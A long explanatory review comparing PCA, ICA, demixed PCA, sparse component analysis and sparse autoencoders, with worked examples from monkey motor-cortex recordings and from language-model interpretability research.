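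With one axis per variable, information about motion and colour in the dot task seemed to fade soon after the dots appeared. But Aoi and colleagues found that every variable had at least two dimensions, and that the information persisted by rotating from one dimension into another. Mante and colleagues had looked for such changes by re-estimating the axes at each moment, and found that these axes captured about as much variance as fixed ones. Aoi and colleagues' account has better support, because their model could still decode motion and colour from held-out trials until the end of the viewing period.

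The assumption of proportional responses can be wrong. Some neurons responded more strongly to one direction of motion than to the other, so the model needed extra terms for the absolute strength of motion and colour. How an analyst codes a variable also matters. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* introduced *optimal* targeted dimensionality reduction, which codes the benefit of an offer as 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. This assumes that going from 4 to 8 changes a neuron's activity four times as much as going from 0 to 1.

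An analyst can also use regression to fill in missing conditions before running demixed PCA, as Kobak and colleagues suggest. A purely additive model works for the three-neuron example but can badly misrepresent a neuron with nonlinear mixing. Suppose a neuron's activity is the product sd, and the condition with s = +1 and d = −1 is missing. The other three conditions have activities of 1, −1 and 1, which the additive model fits perfectly as 1 + s − d. For the missing condition, the model predicts 3, but the true value is −1. Demixed PCA would then find a stimulus signal and a decision signal in a neuron that has only an interaction. In the odour-mixture task, where an interaction component seemed to reflect the rat's confidence, leaving out the pure odours was safer than filling in their missing error trials this way.

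Trials of different lengths remain a problem for the model-based method, one that Aoi and colleagues left to future work. *Low-dimensional encoding of decisions in parietal cortex reflects long-term training history* addresses this problem with a related regression on spike trains. The monkeys could end a trial early by releasing a bar, and the model handles events whose timing varies between trials without stretching the trials.

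Regression can include variables that the experimenter never controlled, provided that each trial has a value for them. *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex* used seven variables, including the probability that the animal's preferred choice had just switched. Demixed PCA would need 128 parts for seven variables. But even a well-fitted regression axis shows only a correlation. *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* argues that targeted methods leave out the interactions between task variables that produce a decision, so the activity they find may not drive the animal's behaviour.

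## How do the three methods compare on the same recordings?

Zimnik and colleagues (Neuron, 2026) ran PCA, ICA, demixed PCA and several other methods on the same recordings from monkey motor cortex. This makes the results easier to compare than results from separate studies, each with its own animals, task and preprocessing. They wanted to test their own method, sparse component analysis (SCA), which looks for components that are each active for only part of the time.

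### The reaching task and the reference

Zimnik and colleagues analysed 124 neurons from one monkey and 130 from another, recorded during a reaching task. Each monkey held its hand at a central point while one of eight targets appeared around it. After a random delay of up to a second, a cue signalled the monkey to reach. It held its hand on the target for 600 milliseconds, received a reward, and moved back to the centre when it chose. The researchers averaged each neuron's activity over trials for each direction. In the main analysis they also subtracted the mean over directions at each time point, which removes condition-independent activity.

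Earlier research found that motor cortex uses one set of dimensions to prepare a reach and another to carry it out, and more recent work found a third for holding a posture. Single neurons mix these processes, and many are active during the delay, the reach and the hold. The comparison tested whether each method could separate the three processes.

Nobody knows the true components in a living brain, so Zimnik and colleagues built a reference from what they knew about the task. They marked three kinds of period in the trial:

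- Preparation runs from the target's appearance to the start of the reach, and also covers the last 300 milliseconds before the return.
- Movement covers the first 300 milliseconds of each reach.
- Posture is the time between the outward movement and preparation for the return.

A method that Elsayed and colleagues published in 2016 then found 12 axes for each kind of period. Each set of axes captures as much of the variance in its own kind of period as possible while staying perpendicular to the other two sets.

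### How SCA separates processes

SCA receives no information about these periods. With D as the decoder and W as the encoder, it minimises

L = ‖X − WDX‖² + λ₁ Σ|DX| + λ₂ ‖WᵀW − I‖².

The first term is the reconstruction error. SCA usually gives more weight to time points with little activity, so that preparation counts as much as movement. The second term adds up the absolute values of all the signals, which favours sparse activity. The third is zero when the encoders of different components are perpendicular. SCA also fixes the length of every encoder at one, because otherwise it could lower the second term by shrinking the signals and lengthening the encoders.

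An example with two processes shows why sparse activity helps. Their encoders are perpendicular, and each process has a signal of 1 while active and 0 otherwise. When only the first is active, the signals are 1 and 0, and their absolute values add up to 1. If the axes rotate by 45 degrees, both signals have an absolute value of 0.71 and the sum rises to 1.41. The reconstruction is identical, but the penalty is higher. When both processes are active, the same rotation changes the signals from 1 and 1 to 1.41 and 0, so the sum falls from 2 to 1.41.

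Suppose each process lasts for a time T and the two overlap for a time τ. The total penalty is 2T on the true axes and 2√2(T − τ) + √2τ on the rotated ones. The true axes have the lower penalty as long as

τ < (2 − √2)T ≈ 0.586T.

If the processes overlap for more than about 58% of their duration, the sparsest axes mix them, so that one axis carries what the processes have in common and the other carries the difference between them. This limit varies somewhat with the strength, duration and number of the processes. Zimnik and colleagues consider it acceptable, and possibly desirable, because there is little reason to call two processes separate if they nearly always occur together in an experiment.

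In the three-neuron example, SCA can't recover the stimulus s and decision d, although ICA can. Because s and d are never zero, they overlap completely, and the sparsity term favours the PCA axes. The third term also favours the PCA axes because the encoders for s and d aren't perpendicular.

The outcome changes if the neurons carry s only in the first half of each trial and d only in the second. Leaving g aside, the average absolute activity, summed over the components, is 1.41 on the true axes and 1.93 on the PCA axes. The sparsity penalty is therefore smaller on the true axes, but the orthogonality penalty is still larger, so the result depends on λ₁ and λ₂.

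Simulations show that looking for sparse activity can find the right axes when the sources are sparse. A blog post about the study, *Sparse component analysis*, simulated two partly overlapping processes and rotated the first two principal components until their activity was as sparse as possible. The rotation raised the average correlation with the true signals from about 0.63 to about 0.85 without changing the subspace. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) also recovered simulated sparse components with versions of nonnegative matrix factorization. In the simulations by Zimnik and colleagues, however, ICA and nonnegative matrix factorization did not consistently recover the true signals.

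### Agreement with the reference

Zimnik and colleagues extracted eight components with each method. Each SCA component had more than 60% of its variance across directions in one kind of period. Two were active during the delay, one only before the return, three during movement, and two while the monkey held its hand on the target. Many of the principal components were active through most of the trial.

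Zimnik and colleagues scored the methods by using regression to predict each component from the reference components of one category, choosing the category that predicted it best. A score of 1 means one category fully accounts for the component.

| Components | Average fit to a single category |
|---|---|
| SCA | 0.93 |
| Weighted PCA | 0.79 |
| Randomly rotated PCA | 0.72 |

Weighted PCA weights time points as SCA does but has no sparsity term. Random rotations score high, probably because regression on 12 reference signals can fit much of any mixture. Weighted PCA covers a quarter of the distance from that baseline to a perfect score, and SCA covers three quarters.

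This separation barely reduced the explained variance. SCA and weighted PCA also predicted the activity of held-out neurons in a held-out direction equally well. Like other tests on held-out neurons, this result supports the subspace, which is nearly the same for both methods, but not SCA's choice of axes within it.

**Demixed PCA** used reach direction as its only task variable. Its components varied strongly with direction, as intended, but they mixed preparation, movement and posture, and they fitted the reference less well than SCA's components did. All three processes depend on direction, so marginalization puts them in the same part of the activity, and demixed PCA has no rule for separating them within that part. If the analyst has already subtracted the mean over directions, the direction part is the whole dataset, and demixed PCA without a ridge penalty reduces to ordinary PCA.

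The test had only one task variable, so it is weak evidence of how well demixed PCA separates task variables. Zimnik and colleagues also regard the result as a mismatch between the labels and their own goal. They saw the same mismatch when monkeys turned a hand pedal. With cycling direction and starting position as labels, demixed PCA found components for those variables but did not separate preparing from stopping.

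Labels for the wrong periods can also make the components worse. When Zimnik and colleagues gave the reference method only two periods, with movement and posture combined, its components mixed those two processes and scored lower than SCA's. A researcher who did not yet know about posture components could easily have combined the periods in the same way.

### ICA and other methods without labels

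A second comparison used one monkey's data and kept the condition-independent activity, partly because nonnegative matrix factorization can't use the negative values that subtracting the mean creates. For each component, an index measured how concentrated its variance across directions was in one of three kinds of period. The index is twice the difference between the largest and smallest of the three periods' shares of that variance, so it runs from 0 for an even spread to 2 for a component confined to one period.

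| Method | Concentration | Gap between largest and smallest share |
|---|---|---|
| SCA | 1.30 | 65 percentage points |
| Nonnegative matrix factorization | 1.30 | 65 percentage points |
| PCA with varimax rotation | 1.12 | 56 percentage points |
| ICA | 1.05 | 53 percentage points |

Varimax here rotates the principal component signals so that, at any moment, a few are large and the rest are small. Zimnik and colleagues include it in their software as a fast approximation to SCA. All four methods separated the periods fairly well, including ICA, despite its lower score. Nonnegative matrix factorization matched SCA's concentration but captured much less variance, because its signals can't rise for one direction and fall below zero for the opposite one.

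Ordinary PCA, factor analysis and sparse PCA did not separate the periods. Sparse PCA favours sparse weights, which help little when the same neurons take part in preparation, movement and posture. Sparse activity was a more useful assumption for this population.

ICA had more trouble when Zimnik and colleagues requested too many components. They fitted 50 and checked whether the same movement components were active in both outward and return reaches. They counted a component as shared if its variance in the reach where it was weaker exceeded a chosen fraction of its variance in the other.

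| Required fraction | Shared in SCA | Shared in nonnegative matrix factorization | Shared in ICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 78% | 56% | 26% |
| 50% | 52% | 30% | 4% |
| 75% | 35% | 7% | 4% |

ICA put the outward and return reaches into almost entirely separate components. An alignment index that doesn't depend on any of these methods suggests that ICA separated them too much. The index is 1 when two sets of activity occupy the same dimensions. It was 0.43 for the outward and return reaches, compared with 0.1 for the delay and the outward reach. Some separation is still reasonable because the return reaches were slower, and the index doesn't show what percentage of components should be shared.

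ICA can split a process this way because it allows two components to have nearly the same encoder. Each component can then cover one part of the process, and both signals look sparse. SCA also split the reaches when Zimnik and colleagues removed its orthogonality term. With that term in place, most of the surplus components contained only noise.

Even with the orthogonality term, SCA's results depended on the animal and on the number of components. In the second monkey, where the alignment index was only 0.29, most of the 24 SCA components were active around either the outward or the return reach, but not both. The data support partial reuse across the two reaches, with more in one monkey than in the other. This is weaker than the claim by Joshua Glaser, a senior author of the study, in Northwestern Medicine's *New Analytic Method Reveals ‘Building Blocks’ of Brain Activity* that the brain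 uses the same underlying mechanism for both reaches.

### How much the comparison can show

SCA's developers ran the comparison and chose the scores. They used SCA's default settings on the reaching data and mostly default settings for the other methods, so they don't seem to have tuned SCA to score higher. But the scores favor the properties that SCA is designed to find. The concentration index is high when components are active in only one period, and the reference has perpendicular axes for different periods. ICA doesn't directly optimize for either property, so a lower score doesn't show that its signals are less independent.

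Zimnik and colleagues acknowledge that the reference is also an assumption. If motor cortex activity is divided differently from the reference, for example between early and late movement, a method could find the true components and still score badly.

SCA's cost function did not guarantee that its components would match the task periods while explaining as much variance as PCA. Zimnik and colleagues also applied SCA to the delay alone, where earlier work gave no reason to expect separate early and late components. They divided the delay into three parts and found that SCA's components were no more concentrated than those of weighted PCA (p = 0.68). SCA therefore does not always create brief components where none exist. With only 20 neurons, however, it missed a real division, and some components were active during both preparation and movement.

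The reaching task suits SCA because the cue and delay separate preparation from movement in time. In other tasks, sensory, memory and decision signals may overlap for much longer, and SCA could then mix them.

In recordings from mating worms, the methods can be tested on behaviour without phases imposed by an experimenter. Zimnik and colleagues analysed eight male worms, with 49 to 54 identified neurons in each, and compared the components with 12 behaviours classified automatically from the worms' movements. The average correlation between a component and its best-matching behaviour was 0.47 for SCA and 0.37 for weighted PCA. Components related to turning gave a large weight to PVV, a neuron that earlier work had shown to drive turning. SCA used neither the behaviours nor the known roles of the cells, so these matches are stronger evidence than agreement with a reference that shares its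 assumptions. However, the researchers compared SCA only with PCA in this test.

SCA also led to a new hypothesis about stopping, because some components became active about half a second before monkeys finished turning the hand pedal. A nonlinear version of SCA, which resembles a sparse autoencoder, found similar components. According to the blog post, the name "stopping" should not be treated as a conclusion, because the activity could reflect preparation to stop, the stopping movement itself or sensory feedback near the target. The components for preparing to cycle each accounted for only 1–2% of the explained variance, so an analyst who kept only the largest components could easily have discarded them.

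No independent group appears to have repeated the full comparison. *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* applied SCA to another motor task, but that study shares a senior author, Mark Churchland, with the original.

All the linear methods compared here also assume that each component has fixed weights over neurons. *Dimensionality reduction beyond neural subspaces with slice tensor component analysis* questions this assumption for a different set of reaching data. It compared ordinary components with components that each describe a sequence of activity across neurons and time, with a separate weight for every trial. The sequence components matched the hand's movements from trial to trial significantly better. When neurons fire in a different order for each reach, even the best fixed weights may miss information about the movement.

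The best choice among PCA, ICA and demixed PCA depends on what the analyst wants to separate and which labels are available.

| | PCA | ICA | Demixed PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | The activity of interest has high variance and lies along perpendicular directions | The sources are independent, and at most one is Gaussian | Labelled variables change the population's activity along different directions |
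| Output | Uncorrelated signals, ordered by variance | Signals as independent as possible, in no fixed order | Separate components for each variable, for interactions and for condition-independent activity |
| Labels needed | None, unless the input is trial averages | None, unless the input is trial averages | Every task variable, with trials for every combination of values |
| Typical failure | Mixes processes that have similar variances or non-perpendicular encoders | Mixes dependent sources, or splits one process when there are too many components | Mixes processes that depend on the same variable, and can attribute unlabelled activity to a label |
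| Question it answers | Which few dimensions contain most of the variance? | Which signals vary independently of one another? | How does the population's activity depend on each labelled variable? |

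## What does a sparse autoencoder assume that the older methods do not?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) assumes that only a few of its components, usually called features, are active at any moment. PCA, ICA and demixed PCA don't require this. The assumption makes it possible for an SAE to return more components than there are neurons.

### The network and its loss

If x is the activity of N neurons at one time point, the SAE computes

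z = f(Dx + b) and x̂ = Wz + c.

The read-out, Dx + b, gives one number for each of F features. The function f sets negative or small numbers to zero, and its outputs are the signals z. The columns of W are the dictionary vectors. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its feature's signal, plus a constant c. Papers on SAEs call D the encoder and W the decoder. F is usually much larger than N, which makes the dictionary overcomplete.

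In the standard version, f only replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the average over time points of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ.

The second term is the L1 penalty, and λ sets its weight. Sparse coding, the relative of ICA from vision research, has the same loss. It searches for the signals that minimize this loss at every time point, whereas an SAE computes its signals in one step.

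The penalty adds up the signals instead of counting the active ones. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain that a count changes in jumps, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow. As in sparse component analysis, the dictionary vectors have length one, so the network can't lower the penalty just by shrinking the signals and lengthening the vectors to compensate.

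The penalty also shrinks the signals. A lone feature with a true strength of a gets a signal of a − λ/2, the value that minimises (a − z)² + λz. Newer versions avoid this in different ways:

- TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest signals at each time point, often between 32 and 150.
- BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some time points can have more active features than others.
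- JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature and leaves signals above it unchanged.
- Gated SAEs use one calculation to decide whether a feature is active and another to decide how strongly.

### More features than dimensions

The main argument for a large dictionary is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features must then share neurons, and their vectors can't all be perpendicular. The hypothesis also assumes that features add. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an artificial vision network, whose activity for a picture of an elephant with a pink ball was close to the sum of its activities for separate pictures of the elephant and the ball.

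Two neurons can illustrate how superposition works. Suppose three features have vectors of length one, 120 degrees apart in the plane of the two neurons' activity. If only feature 1 is active, with a strength of 1, projecting the activity onto the three vectors gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A threshold at zero changes the two negative values to 0, which gives the correct strength for each feature.

PCA can't find these three features because a plane has only two perpendicular axes. If the features are independent and equally variable, the variance is also the same in every direction, so PCA can't single out any pair of axes. Standard ICA can't return three components from two neurons either. A purely linear read-out can't recover all three features because their projections always add up to zero here. The third projection therefore adds nothing to the first two, and only the threshold makes it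 informative.

Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Researchers often cite neurons that respond to several unrelated things as evidence for it, but such neurons can also arise when there are no more features than neurons. In the three-neuron example, every neuron has mixed selectivity even though there are only three signals. An SAE can also find interpretable features where there is no superposition, so finding them doesn't confirm the hypothesis.

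### The assumptions side by side

| | PCA | ICA | Demixed PCA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors that rebuild the activity | Perpendicular | Any angles, but linearly independent | Perpendicular only within one variable's part | Any angles, though strong overlap hinders recovery |
| Relation between signals | Uncorrelated | Independent | Tied to labelled variables | Few active at once |
| Labels for fitting | None | None | All task variables | None |
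| Sparse activity | Not assumed | Not assumed | Not assumed | Essential |
| Sign of the signals | Both | Both | Both | Usually positive only |
| Number of components | At most N | At most N | At most N for each part | Chosen by the analyst |

Because sparse autoencoders restrict signals to positive values, one component of the older methods can become two features. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives the best dictionary for a single signal under a weak penalty. If the signal is at its minimum more than half the time, it gets one feature. Otherwise it gets two features with opposite vectors, one for values above the median and one for values below. Researchers have found such opposite pairs in SAEs trained on Google's language model Gemma 2. In a neural recording, a global population mode that follows alertness would probably split the same way, since alertness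 is rarely at its minimum.

### When recovery is possible in theory

Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from a small number of measurements, says when the features are recoverable from a known dictionary. If at most k of F features are active at once, recovery succeeds with high probability when

N > constant × k log(F/k).

Ignoring the constant factor, a million features with 100 active at a time would need only about 920 dimensions. The theory also requires the dictionary vectors in any small group to be nearly perpendicular to each other.

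An SAE also has to learn the dictionary. Klindt and colleagues cite results showing that sparse coding can still recover the true features, apart from their order and scale, if the activity is sparse enough. But the search has many local optima. The guarantees also weaken when dictionary vectors overlap strongly, because several sparse combinations can then produce nearly the same activity. Barez and colleagues think strong overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models.

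The one-step read-out causes a further loss. In the two-neuron example, suppose feature 1 has strength 1 and feature 2 has strength 0.3. Projecting the activity onto feature 2's vector gives 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the threshold removes feature 2 even though it is present. Different read-out weights can't solve this in general. When up to two features can be active at once, feature 1 is active over 240 degrees of possible directions, but a single threshold can only select one side of a straight line, which covers 180 degrees.

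O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that this gap exists whenever there are more features than dimensions and the read-out must handle every combination of two or more active features. A search for the best signals at each time point could recover all of these combinations. In tests on simulated data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, read-outs with an extra layer recovered the true signals better than an SAE did. They also gave more interpretable features on the language model GPT-2. An analyst who has trained an SAE can keep its dictionary and replace only the read-out with a search at each time point.

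### An SAE on the three neurons

With the shared signal g removed, the three-neuron example has four activity patterns. Let s = +1 mean stimulus A and d = +1 mean a left choice. A dictionary of four features could have one for each separate value: stimulus A, stimulus B, left choice and right choice. Or it could have one for each combination, such as stimulus A with a left choice. Both reconstruct the activity perfectly, but the L1 penalties differ:

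| Stimulus | Choice | Activity of neurons 1, 2 and 3 | Sum of signals, separate values | Sum of signals, combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left | (2, −1, −1) | 2.83 | 2.45 |
| A | Right | (0, −1, 1) | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| B | Left | (0, 1, −1) | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| B | Right | (−2, 1, 1) | 2.83 | 2.45 |
| Mean | | | 2.83 | 1.93 |

If each feature represents a separate value, two features are active at a time, each with a signal of √2. If each feature represents a combination of values, only one is active, and its signal is the length of the activity vector. No dictionary can reconstruct the activity with a smaller total signal, because the length of a sum of vectors never exceeds the sum of their lengths. Training for sparsity therefore favors a single feature for "stimulus A with left choice" over separate features for "stimulus A" and "left choice". The four combination features are the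 principal components for s + d and s − d, each split into a positive and a negative half.

The same thing can happen in language models. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a "red triangle" feature that replaces separate "red" and "triangle" features. The combined feature reconstructs the activity equally well with fewer active features.

TopK gives a different result, which depends on k. If k is 1, only the combination features reconstruct everything. If k is 2, the two dictionaries have the same loss, as do many others. Any two axes in the plane of s and d, each split into halves, reconstruct the activity perfectly with at most two active features, so the rotation ambiguity returns in full.

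As the number of variables grows, a limited dictionary becomes too small to have a separate feature for every combination of their values. With m two-valued variables, it takes 2m features to represent each value separately and 2^m to represent each combination. For ten variables, that is 20 features versus 1,024, so a dictionary of 100 features would have to reuse features across conditions.

Reuse doesn't guarantee that each feature represents a single variable. If we put g back into the example, six features can represent the separate values of g, s and d with a mean L1 penalty of 6.29. If two of the six represent the values of g and the other four represent the combinations of s and d, the penalty falls to 5.40. With eight features, one for each combination of all three variables, it falls to 3.99.

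A sparse autoencoder is more likely to learn independent features separately when each is rarely active. For example, suppose two independent features have perpendicular vectors, and each is either off or on at a fixed strength. If each is on half the time, adding a third feature for when both are on lowers the sparsity penalty by 15%. If each is on 1% of the time, the third feature lowers it by only 0.3%, and the space in a small dictionary is better used for something else. Many topics in a large body of text are that rare, but the stimulus and choice in a typical experiment are not, because every trial has some value of each.

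### Splitting, absorption and the size of the dictionary

The preference for combinations also explains two well-known faults of SAEs, absorption and splitting. Suppose a language model represents "dog" and "labrador" by perpendicular vectors, and a text about labradors activates both with a strength of 1. The penalty is 2 if the SAE uses two separate features, but only 1.41 if it uses a single feature that points midway between them. In absorption, the SAE reduces the penalty by using the "labrador" feature to represent both and leaving the "dog" feature inactive whenever the dog is a labrador. In splitting, a set of narrower features replaces the general one entirely.

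Dorrell shows that this follows from the loss. If one feature is active only when another is, the pair can't belong to an optimal dictionary unless their vectors coincide. Independent features can belong to one, and so can mutually exclusive features that are each off at least half the time. This condition is less strict than ICA's assumption because it depends on which values occur together, not how often. It is necessary but not sufficient, since the separate features for s and d meet it but the combination features give a lower loss.

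A network may therefore represent both "dog" and "labrador" even if no SAE trained on it contains a complete "dog" feature. Separate features in an SAE also don't prove that the network separates them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that when a larger dictionary splits a feature, the split may reflect something in the model, or it may only improve the loss. In a useful split described by Barez and colleagues, a feature for the word "bank" becomes one for investment banks and one for river banks.

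*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports mean absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries. A dictionary that is too narrow instead merges correlated features to reduce the reconstruction error, a fault called hedging. There may be no width that avoids both faults.

The dictionary also doesn't converge on a fixed set of features as it grows. According to *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), earlier work found that when the dictionary doubled in size, only a third of the features were new. The others were sparser versions of features in the smaller dictionary. Dorrell shows that with unlimited features, the L1 loss is lowest when every distinct direction in the data has its own feature. Noise gives each time point in a neural recording a slightly different direction, so a very large dictionary could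 end up with separate features for individual time points. Only time points whose activity lies within λ/2 of the constant c would need no feature.

Matryoshka SAEs address this by training nested dictionaries, in which the first few features must reconstruct the activity on their own and later ones add detail. Training therefore favors keeping general features. The analyst still makes an assumption, but now by choosing the sizes of the nested dictionaries.

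A dictionary also depends on its training data. Dorrell tested an SAE trained on GPT-2's activations on English web text and found no violations of the condition among 14 million pairs of features. Violations appeared when the same SAE processed French, German or computer code. A feature for French loan words, rare in English, was active so often in French text that it was on whenever a certain grammatical feature was. Similarly, an SAE fitted to neurons during one task could describe the same neurons poorly during another.

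### Different features from different random seeds

An SAE starts training from random weights, which affect the features it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on the same layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, and 30% of the features were shared across random seeds. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at equal sparsity. They concluded that a set of SAE features is a useful way to divide up the activity rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

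Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, argue that the disagreement is more orderly than it looks. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their seed, each with 16,384 features and 64 active at a time. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if its dictionary vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with one of that SAE's dictionary vectors. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced that 10% only to about 8%.

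The unstable features were rarer, and removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions. Even when Gerasimov and colleagues compensated for this rarity by removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones, both worsened much less than when the stable features were removed. Unstable features more often responded to surface details, such as word fragments or punctuation.

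The unstable features of one SAE also occupied much the same subspace as those of another, so they were less scattered than random failures would be. A simulation shows how this could arise. Of 100 true features in 32 dimensions, 80 had general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs reliably found the plane but not the same axes within it, which is also how principal components behave when their eigenvalues are nearly equal.

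GPT-2 provides weaker evidence than the simulation. The unstable features in GPT-2 had an effective dimensionality of about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones, so they spanned far more than a plane. Two unrelated subspaces of that size would also overlap considerably. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

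SAEs with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable features, but they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs at similar sparsity, so stability alone is not a reason to prefer a method. One way to avoid this trade-off is to pool features from many SAEs, keep those that recur most often, and briefly retrain. In the GPT-2 tests, this required training several SAEs first, but it gave a stable dictionary that reconstructed the activity about as well as the original.

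The amount of data matters too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens (words or parts of words). For Gemma 2, a BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens had nearly the same reconstruction quality as the one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of the features closely matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. An hour of neural recording in 50-millisecond bins has only 72,000 time points. A dictionary for a few hundred neurons can be far smaller, so these figures don't carry over directly, but good reconstruction of a short recording doesn't show that an SAE would find the same features with more data.

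### Where task structure returns

Fitting an SAE requires no labels, but to name its features, an analyst has to compare each feature's activity with something known, such as the topic of a text or the stimulus on a trial. With many features, some will match by chance. If none of 32,768 features were related to a label, about 1,600 would still pass a test at the 5% level.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied a correction for this to the 512 most active features of an SAE trained on a small language model. The data were film reviews labelled positive or negative. The method creates an artificial copy of each feature, called a knockoff, that has the same correlations with the other features but is related to the label only through its correlations with the real features. A feature counts as a discovery only if it predicts the label sufficiently better than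 its knockoff. The procedure selected 129 features, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries.

That guarantee is approximate here, because Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a Gaussian distribution, and sparse signals are far from Gaussian. The title also overstates what the test can show, since a feature that fails to predict sentiment may still represent something else, and a feature can predict sentiment without playing any part in how the model works.

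A name that fits a feature's strongest responses can still be too broad, covering texts that the feature does not respond to. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts resembling those that activated a feature, then checked whether the feature responded. Of 1,347 features that seemed highly interpretable, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts. Human judges found 79% of a sample of missed texts indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine examples, so the misses were mostly due to the features and not to poor generated texts. The average share of new texts that a feature responded to (its sensitivity) fell as dictionaries grew, as expected from absorption.

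A plausible name does not show that a feature is meaningful. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic labelling could still give some of these features high scores, though few recurred across seeds. Barez and colleagues recommend testing a name by intervention. If the name is right, removing the feature should remove the concept from the model's responses, activating it should produce the concept, and neither should affect much else.

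In a neural recording, the names given to features also depend on which conditions the experiment included. The "stimulus A with left choice" feature from the three-neuron example is active on half the trials with stimulus A and never with stimulus B. An analyst who compared it only with the stimulus would mistake it for an unreliable stimulus feature. Its variance divides equally among stimulus, decision and their interaction, so its demixing index is only 1/3, even though the neurons mix the two signals linearly and have no interaction. To identify the feature correctly, the analyst needs labels for both variables and trials for all four combinations, as demixed PCA does. If the animal always chose left after stimulus A and right after stimulus B, the names "stimulus A", "left choice" and "stimulus A with left choice" would fit the feature equally well.

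## Do sparse autoencoders do better than PCA and ICA in practice?

In language models, SAEs have given more interpretable features than PCA, but carefully fitted ICA does about as well on some tests. For neural recordings, the question is largely open because researchers have mostly tried SAEs without running the older methods on the same data.

The data matrix for a language model has the same form as the one for neurons. Each row is one of the model's internal units, each column is a token, and each entry is the unit's activation, which is its value for that token. Most studies use the residual stream, a list of numbers that every layer of the model reads and updates.

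### The first comparison

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, compared SAE features with principal components, independent components, random directions and single dimensions of the residual stream. Their main model, Pythia-70M, has a residual stream of 512 dimensions, and the SAE had twice as many features. They scored each feature automatically, with a procedure from OpenAI:

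1. Measure the feature's activation on every token in 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long.
2. Show GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments that activate the feature most, and ask it to explain what the feature responds to.
3. Give the explanation to GPT-3.5, and ask it to predict the activation on each token of ten other fragments, five that activate the feature strongly and five random ones.
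4. Take the correlation between predicted and actual activations as the score.

Even the SAE's scores were modest. The first five features in one dictionary averaged 0.31. Among them, the feature for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55 and the one for "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. Across 150 features per method, the SAE clearly beat every alternative in the early layers. ICA, the best of the others, scored about as well as the SAE in layer 4, and the SAE had almost no advantage left in the final layer.

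Dictionaries with fewer features than dimensions scored about as well as overcomplete ones, although they reconstructed less of the activity. The SAE's lead therefore supports choosing axes on which activity is sparse, but it is not evidence for superposition.

An earlier write-up from the same project, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, describes a weakness in the scoring. An explanation can score well just by telling the strong fragments from the random ones, because some directions stay high throughout a passage, such as a passage made up mostly of numbers. Suppose such a direction averages 8 in the five strong fragments and 2 in the five random ones, and varies within each fragment with a standard deviation of 2. An explanation that only tells the two kinds of fragment apart gets a correlation of 0.83, even though it predicts none of the variation from token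 to token within a fragment. In one layer, the SAE did no better than single dimensions on the combined score, but it did better on both kinds of fragment when the researchers scored them separately.

The write-up also shows that PCA's average interpretability depends on how many components an analyst scores. In a layer with 2,048 units, roughly the first 30 principal components were highly interpretable, and the rest were no better than single units. PCA and ICA may also have been at a disadvantage because their components take both positive and negative values. An explanation based on a component's highest values doesn't cover its most negative ones, which may occur in response to something else.

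In later benchmarks such as SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, a language model predicts only whether a feature will be active in each passage, and the score is the share of correct predictions (*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, 2025). Untrained networks can still get high scores, as they did in the tests by Gerasimov and colleagues. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) makes the same point.

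Cunningham and colleagues also ran a causal test, which avoids this problem because it measures what the model does. They gave Pythia-410M sentences in which one person hands something to another and the model has to name the recipient. They then ran the same sentences with a different name, copied the values of selected features from that run into the original one, and measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the new name. Producing the same change in predictions took fewer SAE features than principal components, and smaller edits. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage. The test did not include ICA.

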